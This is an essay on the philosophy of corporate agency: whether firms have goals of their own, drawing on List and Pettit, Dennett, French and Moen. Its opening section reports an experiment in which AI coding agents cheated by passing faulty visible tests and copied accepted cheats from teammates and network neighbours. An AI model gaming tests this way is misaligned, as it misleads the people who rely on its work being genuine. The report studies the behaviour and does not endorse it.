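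When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, rather than to team membership. Agents who worked alone but had read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams who had not read it, and whose record was empty, cheated in 4 of 68. A reorganisation test can therefore mislead whenever the new arrangement also changes what the members know.

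Teammates did influence agents once there was something in the record. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work. Vaid considers whether agents took the word "accepted" as permission or simply learned from the record a method that worked. Both explanations seem partly right. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so permission had some effect. But in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and about a third of the agents who saw them still cheated.

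Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. No submission was labelled as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share who cheated reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

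This spread is more like the traffic jam than a firm pursuing a goal. Each agent reacted to what it saw nearby, and nothing suggests that the network would have found another way to cheat if someone had repaired the test. Not every model reacts this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

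Vaid also included a small replacement test. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only its predecessor's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The habit mostly disappeared after one replacement, whereas Jacobs and Campbell's exaggerated estimates lasted through several changes of membership.

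## What makes a firm an agent

A group can keep up a habit after its founders leave and still not be an agent. Philosophers who think some firms are agents usually start from a definition of an agent that doesn't mention firms, then ask whether a firm could satisfy it.

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them, as *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains. In a person, these states are beliefs and desires. The definition is *functional*, meaning that it specifies what the states do and leaves open what they consist of.

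A firm's stock ledger can function as a belief. Suppose the radiator manufacturer buys more steel whenever its ledger shows fewer than fifty radiators. If the ledger wrongly shows fewer than fifty, the firm will buy steel it doesn't need. An office photograph of the warehouse also shows the stock, but it doesn't function as a belief because nothing the firm does depends on it.

### Predicting a system from its goals

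It is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and working out its best move, than by studying its circuits or program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called making such assumptions taking the *intentional stance*, in a 1987 book of that name. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way across a wide range of situations really has beliefs and desires, because that is all it means to have them. He saw no reason to credit a lectern with a mind, because saying that it wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall and believes it is there doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already.

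Dennett also imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. Watching a stockbroker order shares in General Motors, they would predict each motion of his fingers on the telephone. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

The intentional stance offers a way to check whether a firm meets List and Pettit's definition without first finding where its beliefs are stored. We can predict that an airline will respond if a rival cuts its fares to New York, even if we don't know who works in the airline's pricing department. Someone who read every email in that department might know exactly how the fare came down, but not realise that it would have come down even if half the staff had been on holiday.

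But successful prediction isn't enough if conditions never change, as with the bakery that looked like a profit-maximiser until the price of flour doubled.

### Decision structures, reasoning and procedures

Peter French made an influential early case for firms as agents in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He used Donald Davidson's idea that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under some true description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly warns a burglar is the agent of the warning because he turned on the light intentionally. To apply this idea to a corporation, French had to explain how the corporation itself, and not only its executives, could act intentionally.

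French's answer was the *corporate internal decision structure*, a chart of posts and levels of authority together with rules for recognising which decisions are the corporation's own. He imagined three executives at Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. They have many reports from lower-level staff, and the writers' private motives have been diluted as the reports passed up the hierarchy. If the executives vote by the authorised procedure and the decision carries out established policy, French thought we could redescribe what they did as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for its own reasons.

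Two friends who run a market stall and decide everything as they go along have no such structure, so on French's account their business isn't an agent. A firm whose structure exists mainly on paper is a harder case. Critics such as the philosopher John Danley objected that official charts don't reflect how companies actually decide. Tarnside's rules may assign decisions on large loans to a credit committee, while in practice a regional director makes them by telephone. If only the written rules count, many of Tarnside's actual decisions aren't its own, but if usual practice counts, it becomes hard to separate the lender's decisions from the director's. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues note in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law* that business ethicists have never reached a consensus on French's further claim that corporations are moral agents.

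List and Pettit put more weight on how a group reasons. Pettit argued in 2003 that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma, and will have to resolve it by holding the group as a whole to standards of reason. He later described a simple way to do this, the *straw-vote procedure*. Members vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes conflict, they find the smallest inconsistent set and discuss which vote in it to give up. Under this procedure, Tarnside's directors would have had to reconsider their vote against borrowing along with their votes on the dividend and the refurbishment. Whichever they dropped, the board would have ended up with at least one position that a majority had rejected.

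The members must also go along with their own parts in the procedure and accept other people's. Pettit counts an ant colony as a group agent too, but its members contribute more or less mechanically. On his account, a company needs settled ways of updating its views that would survive a change of staff. A partnership that votes on each question separately and lives with the contradictions would not qualify as an agent. On a strict reading, neither would the radiator firm, since it pursues sales in the autumn and lower stock in the spring without ever reconciling them. But Pettit requires only reliability in normal circumstances, so a firm with some unresolved conflicts can qualify.

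Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how a group could undertake anything unless it were already an agent. Pettit's human chain on the beach suggests an answer, because the strangers acted together without being a group agent. People can presumably agree on a decision procedure in the same way.

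Michael Bratman's account requires less shared reasoning. His earlier work analysed small groups acting together, and *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) extends it to institutions, which he sees as resting on social rules of procedure. A college might have a rule that a committee decides whom to admit. A core of participants share a policy of following the rule, while others may comply only for their wages or to avoid trouble. The committee's decision is an institutional intention if it settles the question and guides later plans, as a person's intention does, and not every member has to share it.

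Bratman also doesn't require the institution to have the wide range of connected beliefs and desires that a person has. A company whose directors agree to close a branch for different reasons can intend to close it without having any view about why. On List and Pettit's account, the company would also have to keep this decision consistent with its others. A family firm would fail even Bratman's looser conditions if the founder's heirs gave the staff conflicting orders and recognised no procedure for settling whose orders stood.

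### From a crowd to a corporation

A crowd leaving a stadium seems to have a goal, but it has no representation of the gates that could guide it. If one gate is shut, most people will head for another. In a crush, though, people at the back keep pressing forward even when those at the front know the gate is locked, because nothing connects what one part of the crowd knows with what another part does. Stewards with radios would begin to give the crowd such a representation by passing that information to the back.

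A price system is a harder case. Under textbook conditions, a competitive market produces the same output as a planner who wanted the largest total gain for buyers and sellers, so someone who took the intentional stance towards the market would often predict it well. The prediction fails when sellers get in one another's way. Suppose N boats fish a bay, each lands fish worth 20 − N thousand pounds a month, and each costs £4,000 a month to run. The catch is too small to affect the price of fish. A planner would stop at eight boats, each making a profit of £8,000 a month. But boats keep joining as long as there is a profit to be made, so the bay ends up with sixteen boats and no profit.

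If the harbour authority limits the fleet to eight boats, the owners may buy bigger nets until the profit is gone again. Each owner is only trying to land more fish, but the return of the bad result by a new route looks like the pursuit of a goal. If the authority instead gives each boat a fixed share of a limited catch, the profits return, and nobody looks for another way to eliminate them.

Whether a cartel qualifies as an agent depends on how it is organised. The two competing firms in the earlier example would both earn more if they agreed to make 15 units each instead of 20. If the cost of a unit then rises from 40 to 50, the best joint plan is to make 12.5 units each. An informal agreement to make 15 does not determine whether the firms will adopt the new plan. A cartel with an office that collects sales figures, resets the quotas and fines cheats would probably adopt it. That cartel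 has a goal, tracks its circumstances and acts accordingly, so it meets the definition even though each member would like to cheat.

A shell company that exists only to hold the title to its owner's flat doesn't meet this standard for agency. The company can own property and go to court, but it monitors nothing, and its director signs whatever the owner's solicitor sends. French's account might formally count it as an agent, since it has a registered director and rules for passing resolutions. But if the account requires that a decision structure actually be used to make decisions, the shell doesn't qualify there either.

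Firms with one owner differ among themselves. When a plumber with no staff registers a company, its goals and beliefs are simply the plumber's. Pettit accepts that a group which follows a single dictator can look like one individual who has gained extra hands, and Townsend reports that he calls realism about such group agents redundant. (Realism here is the view that some groups are agents, and that saying so is more than shorthand.)

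Suppose a vet owns twelve animal clinics and wants to treat as many animals as the money allows. She sets up purchasing rules, monthly reports and a management committee, then goes sailing for three months. While she is away, a drug supplier raises its prices and the clinics switch to another. She still thinks the old supplier is the cheapest, so anyone who predicted the clinics' orders from her beliefs would get them wrong. The clinics share her goal but have different information and their own way of acting on it. That seems enough to make the business an agent in List and Pettit's sense.

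Tarnside has records, committees and a board that adjusts the branch ranking, so it probably counts as an agent on all three accounts. Size alone wouldn't make a firm an agent. A holding company that owns forty unrelated businesses and only passes on their dividends may hardly be an agent, even if each of those businesses is one.

### Agency without divergence, and divergence without agency

A firm can be an agent even if its goals do not diverge from those of its members. Suppose everyone who works at the clinics came to share the owner's wish to treat as many animals as possible. There would then be no divergence, not even the weak kind, but the purchasing rules and the committee would work as before. If the business was an agent when the receptionists only wanted their wages, it would be strange for it to stop being one because they had come to care about its purpose.

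The fishery shows that unwanted results don't make an agent either.

| | Members want the result | No member personally wants the result |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent** | The clinics, with devoted staff | Tarnside, which pursues new accounts |
| **Not an agent** | The strangers who rescue the child | The bay with sixteen boats |

Arguably, the fishery isn't strictly a case of divergence, because it has no effective goal to compare with anyone's. A clearer example would be a family investment company whose articles, written by a great-grandfather who loved trains, require it to keep half its money in railway shares. Every quarter, a clerk buys or sells shares to restore that proportion. The owners, the directors and the clerk would all prefer something else, but the family members can't agree on how to change the articles.

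The company reliably returns to a target that nobody there personally wants, but it responds to little besides changes in share prices. If the government nationalised the railways, the company's procedures wouldn't specify what to buy instead. By Pettit's standard of purposive flexibility, the company isn't an agent, so even strong divergence from members' personal goals isn't sufficient for agency.

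Divergence can still be useful evidence. When everyone at the clinics works towards the same end, an observer can't easily tell whether the organisation or the staff's enthusiasm is responsible. If the staff lost their enthusiasm and the business still found new ways to treat more animals, the organisation would be the better explanation. But the new ways it found would be most of the evidence for agency, since the company with the railway shares also carries on without enthusiasm.

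### Does the definition cover too much?

A tabletop robot can meet this definition, so it may seem too broad to tell us anything important about firms. It also implies that a firm can contain many smaller agents. Tarnside's forty branches each have a goal, records and a manager who acts on both, so each branch may be an agent, as may the lender's marketing department and several of its committees.

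What makes a firm an agent depends partly on what "agent" means, and philosophers use the word for very different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intentions, but beings that can't act intentionally also seem capable of genuine agency. If the word is used broadly, calling a firm an agent is a modest claim that doesn't imply the firm is conscious or has the standing of a human being.

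Pettit adds that we deal with companies in a way that we can't deal with robots or ant colonies, because companies make commitments. Suppose a man tells a friend that he intends to help her move house, and then doesn't turn up. If he was only reporting his state of mind, he can excuse himself by saying that he misread his own mind or that he changed it. In Pettit's terms, he *avows* the intention if he gives up the first excuse, and *pledges* it if he gives up both.

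On Pettit's account, an authorised spokesperson can't misread a group's attitudes, because the group comes to hold an attitude when the spokesperson announces it and the members go along. The group's statements about its attitudes are therefore always avowals. A group can also pledge an intention if it gains enough from being reliable. Tarnside might promise a town that it will keep its branch open for ten years, and then keep the promise because other towns are watching. It couldn't pledge to keep believing that the branch is profitable, since that belief has to depend on the accounts.

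Companies depend on such commitments to customers, lenders and employees, who can hold them to what they said. Nobody can make an agreement with the sixteen boats as a group, because no one can speak for them. This reply explains why firms matter to us more than robots do, but it doesn't narrow the definition. Pettit himself says that a group agent could, strictly speaking, form without the capacity for commitment, although he thinks it would inevitably develop that capacity.

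Signing contracts is also a poor test on its own, since even a shell company can do it. And what a spokesperson announces may have little effect on what a firm does. Wells Fargo's statement of values put the customer's needs first while its branches tried to increase the number of products they sold. Pettit could say that the bank avowed a goal and failed to live up to it, and many of its customers would agree. But anyone trying to predict the bank's next sales plan would have done better to ignore the avowal.

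Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, also start from how people treat companies. Philosophical theories of trust generally hold that we can trust only moral agents, and people talk, behave and theorise as if they trusted corporations. Tallant and Pouryousefi take this as a reason to believe that corporate agents really exist. A sceptic could accept that people talk this way but reply that they merely rely on the company, as they rely on a bridge, or that they trust the people who run it.

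The philosopher Tim Mulgan would restrict agency much more severely. As Mansell and colleagues describe his proposal, we should recognise only morally reliable corporate groups as agents, to avoid a future dominated by groups with no regard for human beings. That may be a good reason to deny some companies rights or powers, but it is a less convincing reason to deny that they are agents. A company that plans for years to hide its pollution acts on goals and information just as an honest one does.

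### Would the firm change its policy?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a more exact test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

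Suppose a firm makes lamps for £40 each and sells 100 − p of them a day at a price of p pounds. Its daily profit is

(p − 40)(100 − p),

which is highest at £70, where it sells 30 lamps and earns £900. If customers become more sensitive, so that the firm sells only 100 − 1.25p lamps, the best price is £60. The firm then earns £500, compared with £375 if it keeps charging £70.

Now suppose the firm has always added 75% to its costs, which also gives a price of £70. It would have looked like a profit-maximiser while demand stayed the same, but the formula, like the rock, doesn't adapt, and still gives £70 after demand has changed. If the directors notice the lost profit and replace the formula, the larger system that includes them does adapt. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. It won't adjust if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would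 have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

To find out what an agent is after, Kenton and colleagues distinguish between variables, such as price, sales and profit, and *mechanisms*, the rules by which each variable depends on others. The demand curve is the mechanism for sales, and the firm's pricing policy is the mechanism for price. The price is a decision, and some variable U is one of its goals, if two things hold:

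- The pricing policy responds to a change in the mechanism for U even when U no longer affects anything else.
- The pricing policy stops responding when the price no longer affects anything.

We could test whether sales are a goal for the lamp firm by having the government guarantee it a fixed profit, whatever it sells. If the firm then ignores changes in demand, it pursued sales only for profit. If it keeps adjusting the price to sell more lamps, sales are a goal in themselves. To check the second condition, we could have a regulator fix what customers pay, so that the firm's price list has no effect. A firm that chose its prices for their results would have no reason to keep revising the list when demand changed.

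Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents, decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy. Real firms often don't, and a manager who only aims to meet a profit target may leave the price at £70 until profit falls below it. Another is that experimenters can change each mechanism and make the agent aware of the change, which is practical in a computer simulation but rarely in an economy.

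The result also depends on how finely one describes the system. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning program has one part that estimates how much reward each action will bring and another that picks the action with the highest estimate. The program contains two agents when described in detail, one aiming at accurate estimates and the other at high estimated reward, but it is a single agent aiming at actual reward when described more coarsely. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions.

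A firm could work the same way. Suppose it pays one department bonuses for forecasting profit accurately and another for choosing the plan with the highest forecast. Neither department's bonus depends on actual profit, yet the firm will adjust its plans to earn more. This example comes about as close as any can to strong divergence from role goals, though whoever designed the bonuses probably had the job of raising profit.

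The procedure can fail when two agents share a goal. In an example with a person and a robot that helps her, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. The procedure would presumably treat the vet and her clinics as one agent too. So it could detect goal-directed behaviour at the clinics, but not establish whether the business was an agent distinct from its owner.

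### Looking inside the firm

Dennett's stance and the test of changing a firm's circumstances both seem to let an observer interpret a firm without knowing what its managers think, just as we can interpret a person without knowing what her neurons are doing. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, rejects this comparison. He accepts that we should identify a group's beliefs, desires and intentions by interpreting it, but argues that our main evidence should be the intentional states of the members who take part in its internal processes.

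Suppose demand changes and the lamp firm keeps its price at £70. The firm may be applying a formula without thinking, its sales figures may be three months late, or its directors may believe that a lower price would make the lamps look cheap. These possibilities look the same from outside. The unchanged price counts against the firm being an agent only in the first case, and we would have to talk to the managers or read their emails to know whether that is what happened. At Wells Fargo, too, much of the evidence that the division was protecting its cross-sell metric came from what its managers wrote to one another.

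However, members can be wrong about their own firm's goals. If Tarnside's directors sincerely believe that the lender exists to help its customers, they will name the wrong goal in interviews. An investigator would learn more by asking about particular decisions, such as why the directors changed the branch ranking in a year when new accounts fell, and comparing the answers with what the lender did.

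## Whether a firm's goals reduce to those of its members

An investigator who asks Tarnside's directors why they changed the branch ranking learns about the lender from its members. If facts about individuals could explain everything the lender does, there might be no need to credit Tarnside itself with goals. *Eliminativists* hold that there are no group agents, and that good explanations of what any group does refer only to individuals.

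Realists such as List and Pettit agree that a firm consists of nothing but people organised in a certain way, but they think we would misunderstand some firms if we didn't treat them as agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act, a firm has to keep its attitudes consistent.
2. No rule can guarantee this if it settles each issue by the members' views on that issue alone.
3. So the members' views on an issue don't always determine the firm's attitude to it.
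4. When they don't, and the firm's attitude explains what it does, the attitude belongs to the firm.

The claim about rules comes from List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, which doesn't apply to a firm whose owner decides everything. The claim about consistency is easier to doubt. Suppose the three workers who had to vote on giving up their pay rise decide each question separately. They resolve that the danger is serious, that the equipment would work, that they can bear the loss, and that they won't buy the equipment. The company can act on these resolutions by doing nothing. It runs into difficulty only later, such as when an inspector asks why it ignored a danger it considers serious.

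### Depending on the members as a whole

The conclusion that members' views don't settle the firm's attitude issue by issue is weaker than it sounds. A second company might have three workers who all think the danger is slight. Like the original company, it votes on the three questions and draws the conclusion that follows.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the equipment work? | Is the loss bearable? | Workers who favour the pay cut | Company's decision |
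|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workers | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | None | Cut pay |
| Other workers | No, 3 to 0 | Yes, 3 to 0 | Yes, 3 to 0 | None | Don't cut pay |

The workers' opinions of the pay cut are the same in each company, but the companies decide differently. Working out a company's decision exactly therefore requires knowing all nine answers and the procedure, not just those opinions. List and Pettit accept that a firm's attitudes can't change unless something changes in its members or in how they are organised, a kind of dependence philosophers call *supervenience*. They add that the firm's attitude to one issue may depend on the members' whole sets of views.

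A tennis player can win a match 7–6, 0–6, 7–6 after winning fewer points than her opponent, so point totals don't determine the winner. The winner still follows from the sequence of points and the scoring rules. Similarly, *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. A firm may often have to believe what few of its members believe, and its belief about one matter may depend on their attitudes to other matters. But it doesn't follow that facts about the firm can't be reduced to facts about individuals, or that nobody could predict the firm from facts about its members.

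List and Pettit can answer that the procedure matters as well. The original workers, with the same opinions, would have rejected the pay cut if they had voted on it directly. But an eliminativist can include the procedure in the explanation, since it operates only because the workers accept and follow it. Realists need to show that the firm, and not the people running it, controls what the firm concludes.

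### How anyone knows what a group intends

In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) accepts that a group can't always be fully rational if its intentions follow by a rule from its members' attitudes. List and Pettit conclude that some group intentions don't follow by a rule, while Flanagan concludes that some aren't fully rational.

Flanagan's argument starts from how we find out what someone intends. A prime minister's spokesman may misreport her plans, but she knows what they are and can tell him. A company has spokespeople too, but it cannot introspect and tell them what it intends. According to Flanagan, we can discover what a group intends only by learning what its members think, usually from their votes, and knowing which rule turns those views into a decision. Any group intention we can identify must therefore follow from members' attitudes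 by a rule. Such rules sometimes produce decisions that conflict with the group's beliefs, and people still treat these as the group's decisions.

Flanagan's best evidence comes from courts. In the *Tidewater* case of 1949, the US Supreme Court upheld a statute although a majority of the justices rejected each argument for it. One dissenter, Felix Frankfurter, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers still say that the Court upheld the statute. Flanagan notes that courts in this position don't hold a further vote on which of their inconsistent views to revise. List and Pettit's straw-vote procedure would require something like this, but Flanagan points out that a majority vote on what to revise would itself be a rule. With three or more possible revisions, it could also produce a cycle.

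People are less tolerant of cycles. When the majority preferences of Tarnside's directors formed a cycle, nobody could have said which use of the money the board intended. Flanagan therefore suggests that a group intention need only meet a minimal standard of rationality, which rules out such cycles but lets a group act against its own beliefs. On this view, groups can still be agents, though they are less like people than List and Pettit suppose.

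Flanagan's argument works well for a court that decides one case at a time by vote, but less well for a firm whose direction we infer from years of behaviour. No vote committed Wells Fargo's branch division to putting the cross-sell metric first. Investigators could identify that goal from what the division did each time growth slowed, without a rule for combining members' attitudes. Flanagan can reply that the most revealing evidence was still what individual managers wrote. But those messages helped explain a pattern of conduct, and no voting rule combined them into a goal.

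### Workers who vote tactically

So far, we have assumed that the workers in the pay-cut example answer each question honestly. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) argues that realism about group agency depends on this assumption, and that people who care about a decision often have reason to lie.

Worker A thinks the danger is serious but opposes the pay cut because he doubts the equipment. If he votes that the danger is slight, worker B will agree with him, and the pay cut will fail. Officially, the company then believes that the danger is slight, although two of its three workers think it is serious. It holds this belief because A knew the truth and voted against it to keep his pay rise. Someone who treated the company as an agent might instead look for evidence that had misled it, and there was none.

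Each worker can tell two such lies, and any one of the six would defeat the pay cut. If all three workers vote no on everything, the company will unanimously reject three claims, each of which most of its workers believe. In Moen's example of a political party, all three members believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them oppose a policy to reduce emissions. If those two vote against every premise that supports the policy, the party officially denies something that all its members believe.

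Lying can also mean that the choice of procedure makes no difference, though List and Pettit thought this choice gave a group some control over its own attitudes. In another of Moen's examples, a committee decides whether to give an academic a permanent job, which requires her to be both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, one thinks she is only a good researcher, and one thinks she is only a good teacher. If everyone is honest, she gets the job when the committee votes on research and teaching separately, but not when it votes on the job itself. If everyone votes tactically, the two members who think she fails a requirement vote against her on both research and teaching, so she is rejected under either procedure.

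| Procedure | Members care most about who gets the job | Members care most about the committee's view of her research or teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on research and teaching | No job | Job |
| Vote on the job | No job | Job |

Now the procedure makes no difference, and the members' priorities determine the outcome. The right-hand column is a little strange, since it includes professors who would give someone a permanent job just to protect a finding about her teaching. The left-hand column is much more plausible, and it is enough to pose a problem for realists.

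The three workers can answer their three questions in 512 different combinations. If they answer honestly, the pay cut passes in 64 of them. If instead each worker who wants the cut votes yes to everything and each worker who doesn't votes no to everything, it passes in only 22, exactly those in which most workers want it. In the other 42, honest voting commits the company to a pay cut that most of its workers oppose, and tactical voting prevents it. The argument that the company has an attitude to the pay cut separate from its workers' attitudes relies on those 42 cases.

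### How realists could reply

List and Pettit knew about tactical voting but didn't regard it as a threat to realism. Changing the voting rule won't remove the problem, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting procedure with at least three possible outcomes is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. Franz Dietrich and List later extended this result to votes on logically connected claims. A remedy must therefore consider what the voters want.

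List and Pettit discuss two remedies. One is to choose a procedure that suits the members' existing concerns. Workers who care only about the pay cut have no reason to lie if they vote directly on it. Moen replies that the result will then simply reflect what the workers want. The other is to change what the members care about, perhaps by creating a culture in which colleagues respect honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen thinks this would work only if people knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval and actually disapproved of the lies. Workers pleased to have kept their pay rise are unlikely to reproach A for saving it. According to Moen, List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to bring about such a change.

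Firms can also ask people who don't gain or lose from the decision. A visiting engineer who receives the same fee whatever she says about the danger has less reason to lie than a worker whose pay depends on the answer. Many business decisions rest on answers from lawyers, engineers and accountants whose role goal is to get the answer right. But roles can also make the problem worse, as they did at Wells Fargo, where sales jobs rewarded false reports. Moen's objection therefore applies much more strongly to some firms and decisions than to others.

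Realists can also deny that the company believes everything its workers vote for, because on the functional definition an attitude has to affect what the company does. Suppose a supplier offers free rubber gloves a month after A's lie, and the workers accept them because they think the danger is serious. The company then behaves as if the danger is serious, and the false vote looks more like the office photograph of the warehouse than like the stock ledger. Realists therefore don't have to attribute a foolish belief to the company. But votes, which the realist argument started from, may then be weak evidence of a firm's attitudes.

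This reply fails if the false vote binds later meetings. The company will turn down the gloves because it has already decided the danger is slight, and A will have to choose between protecting himself and admitting why he voted as he did.

### Group agents as a useful fiction

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) adds that whoever sets the agenda can often control the result without anyone lying. In the workers' company, an owner who wants the pay cut to fail can put only the pay cut on the ballot. An owner who wants the safety equipment can have the members vote separately on the danger, the equipment and the cost. The second owner gets a result that nobody would vote for directly, but we can explain it by the owner's choice of questions without attributing a mind to the company.

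Moen relies on a principle of parsimony, under which we should credit a system with no more intelligence or rationality than we need to understand its behaviour. If we can explain a group through its members, we have no reason to count it as another agent. *Fictionalists* think it can still be useful to talk about groups as agents, even though such talk isn't literally true. Moen adopts Pettit's distinction between three ways of using such talk.

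As an *expressive* fiction, "Tarnside wants more accounts" is a short way of describing what some people at Tarnside want. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin thought writers spoke of groups this way for brevity. A *pragmatic* fiction lets people deal with a group through its representative, as when Thomas Hobbes treated the majority's voice in an assembly as the voice of everyone in it. A *theoretical* fiction helps predict behaviour. Scholars of international relations, for instance, may model a country as wanting to cut its defence spending if its neighbour does, without believing that countries have minds.

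Pettit thinks the last kind of fiction is unstable. On Dennett's account, a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing them to it, so a successful enough theory of group agents is no longer fiction. Moen replies that prediction isn't enough if individuals control the group and their motives explain its behavior more accurately. A forecaster might predict an airline's fares by treating the airline as an agent, while admitting that its managers' motives would better explain why the fares changed.

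That reply is persuasive when we know the managers' motives independently, but Moen sometimes infers them from the result. If a committee member votes honestly and the group reaches a conclusion she rejects, Moen infers that she cared more about one of the premises. If she lies to prevent that conclusion, Moen infers that she cared more about the conclusion. Preferences inferred this way can fit either result, so they explain little unless we can tell from her emails, her other votes or her pay what she wanted before the vote.

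### Who holds the contracts

Jensen and Meckling, who compared firms with markets, made a similar denial on economic grounds. They called the firm a legal fiction, meaning that the law treats an organisation as if it were an individual, when it is really a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts.

But if the firm doesn't hold these contracts, it is hard to say who does. A teller at Tarnside has an employment contract with the lender, not with its shareholders. If Tarnside had 3,000 shareholders and 400 employees, direct contracts between every shareholder and every employee would require 1.2 million agreements. Whenever a shareholder sold all her shares to a newcomer, 400 of those agreements would need a new party. In reality, the teller can work for years without knowing who owns the shares. A bankrupt shareholder's creditors can't seize the branch furniture either, because it belongs to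 Tarnside. The wheat market, by contrast, owns no wheat and can't sign a contract with a farmer.

David Gindis (2016), in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, argues that people in this debate confuse several meanings of "person". In law, a person is anything that can have legal relations such as rights and duties, and the word comes from the term for an actor's mask. A legal person doesn't have to be human, rational or morally responsible. Tarnside's legal personality is therefore no more fictional than a contract or a mortgage, and it affects who owns what and who can sue whom.

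Gindis's definition does not establish the realist claim that firms have goals of their own. We can learn from the law who the parties to a contract are, but not whether Tarnside is trying to gain accounts. The shell company that held the title to its owner's flat was also a legal person, but it had no goals of its own. Jensen and Meckling could accept that Tarnside holds contracts and still maintain that its behaviour is a balance between its members' conflicting aims.

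### Acting for the firm

Even if a firm has goals of its own, people have to carry them out. List and Pettit think members can identify with a group so closely that their attitudes come under its "automatic guidance". A member then acts from the group's point of view, and can return to his or her own after work.

In *Agent-Switching, Plight Inescapability, and Corporate Agency*, Leffler argues that nobody can switch in this way. Suppose baby formula is scarce and a shop assistant wants it to be cheap enough for poor families, but the shop's owner decides to raise the price. The assistant puts the higher price on the shelf. On the realist view, she has temporarily set her own aims aside and is acting on the company's desire.

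Leffler's objection draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that we can't escape having to act. Even someone who decides to do nothing has made a choice, and a moment later she has to choose again. Unless something outside her agency stops her, such as a blow to the head, the assistant always has to decide what to do in light of her own reasons and plans. She may raise the price because she needs her wages, wants a bonus, or thinks employees should obey, and all of these are her reasons. Leffler says the same would be true if she and the company both wanted a higher price, because two agents who want the same thing still have two separate desires.

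People do seem to switch when they say things like "the company wants to raise prices, but I don't". Leffler thinks we can explain this without supposing that the company wants anything. An owner who says it may be lying, or may have changed his mind, given in to pressure from the board, or been playing a part, as a poker player does when bluffing. Leffler concludes that we should prefer accounts on which corporate action consists of individuals acting on their own attitudes, such as Bratman's account of shared intentions.

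This is a good objection to the idea that employees take on a company's state of mind. But realists may not need that idea, although Leffler thinks they all do. On the functional definition, a company needs people who reliably do what its goal requires, and a role goal can be enough to make them do it. An assistant who raises prices only to earn her wages helps the company pursue profit without sharing its desire for profit, just as the cells in her hand help her hold a price tag without wanting to hold it.

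*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) raises a different problem by arguing that no basic mental state both represents the world, as beliefs do, and motivates us to change it, as desires do. For example, people can want things they think are bad, and can still want a drink after deciding they have no reason to have one. If desires also represented how things are, we would expect them to respond to evidence as beliefs do.

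The paper then considers a fire brigade. When the alarm rings, the brigade learns of a fire and is immediately ready to put it out. If its information and motivation were separate, it could receive the alarm without being motivated to act. According to the paper, this couldn't happen to a brigade whose central aim is putting out fires. So the best realist explanation would give the brigade a single state that both represents the fire and motivates the brigade to put it out. Since there are no such states, the paper concludes that organisations don't have mental states.

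The brigade probably doesn't need such an unusual state. It could have a standing goal of putting out fires and a separate record of where they are, just as a person can have a standing wish to avoid rain and then see dark clouds. The paper's objection is that the two might fail to connect. But a brigade that ignores one alarm because of a mix-up in the control room is still a fire brigade, though it has malfunctioned. An insurer that only wanted to estimate its losses could use the same alarm record, which suggests that the information and the motivation are separate.

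### Explaining members without explaining the firm away

Kirk Ludwig (2017), in *Do Corporations Have Minds of Their Own?*, argues that ordinary statements about companies need not be false. He analyses them through *status roles*, which are positions that exist because people accept them and that someone fills partly by making decisions. A manager at the lamp firm, for example, can order glass on its behalf because others accept that her signature counts as the firm's. Ludwig calls this *proxy agency*. A solicitor who signs for a client is also a proxy, and we don't need to imagine a third agent made up of the two.

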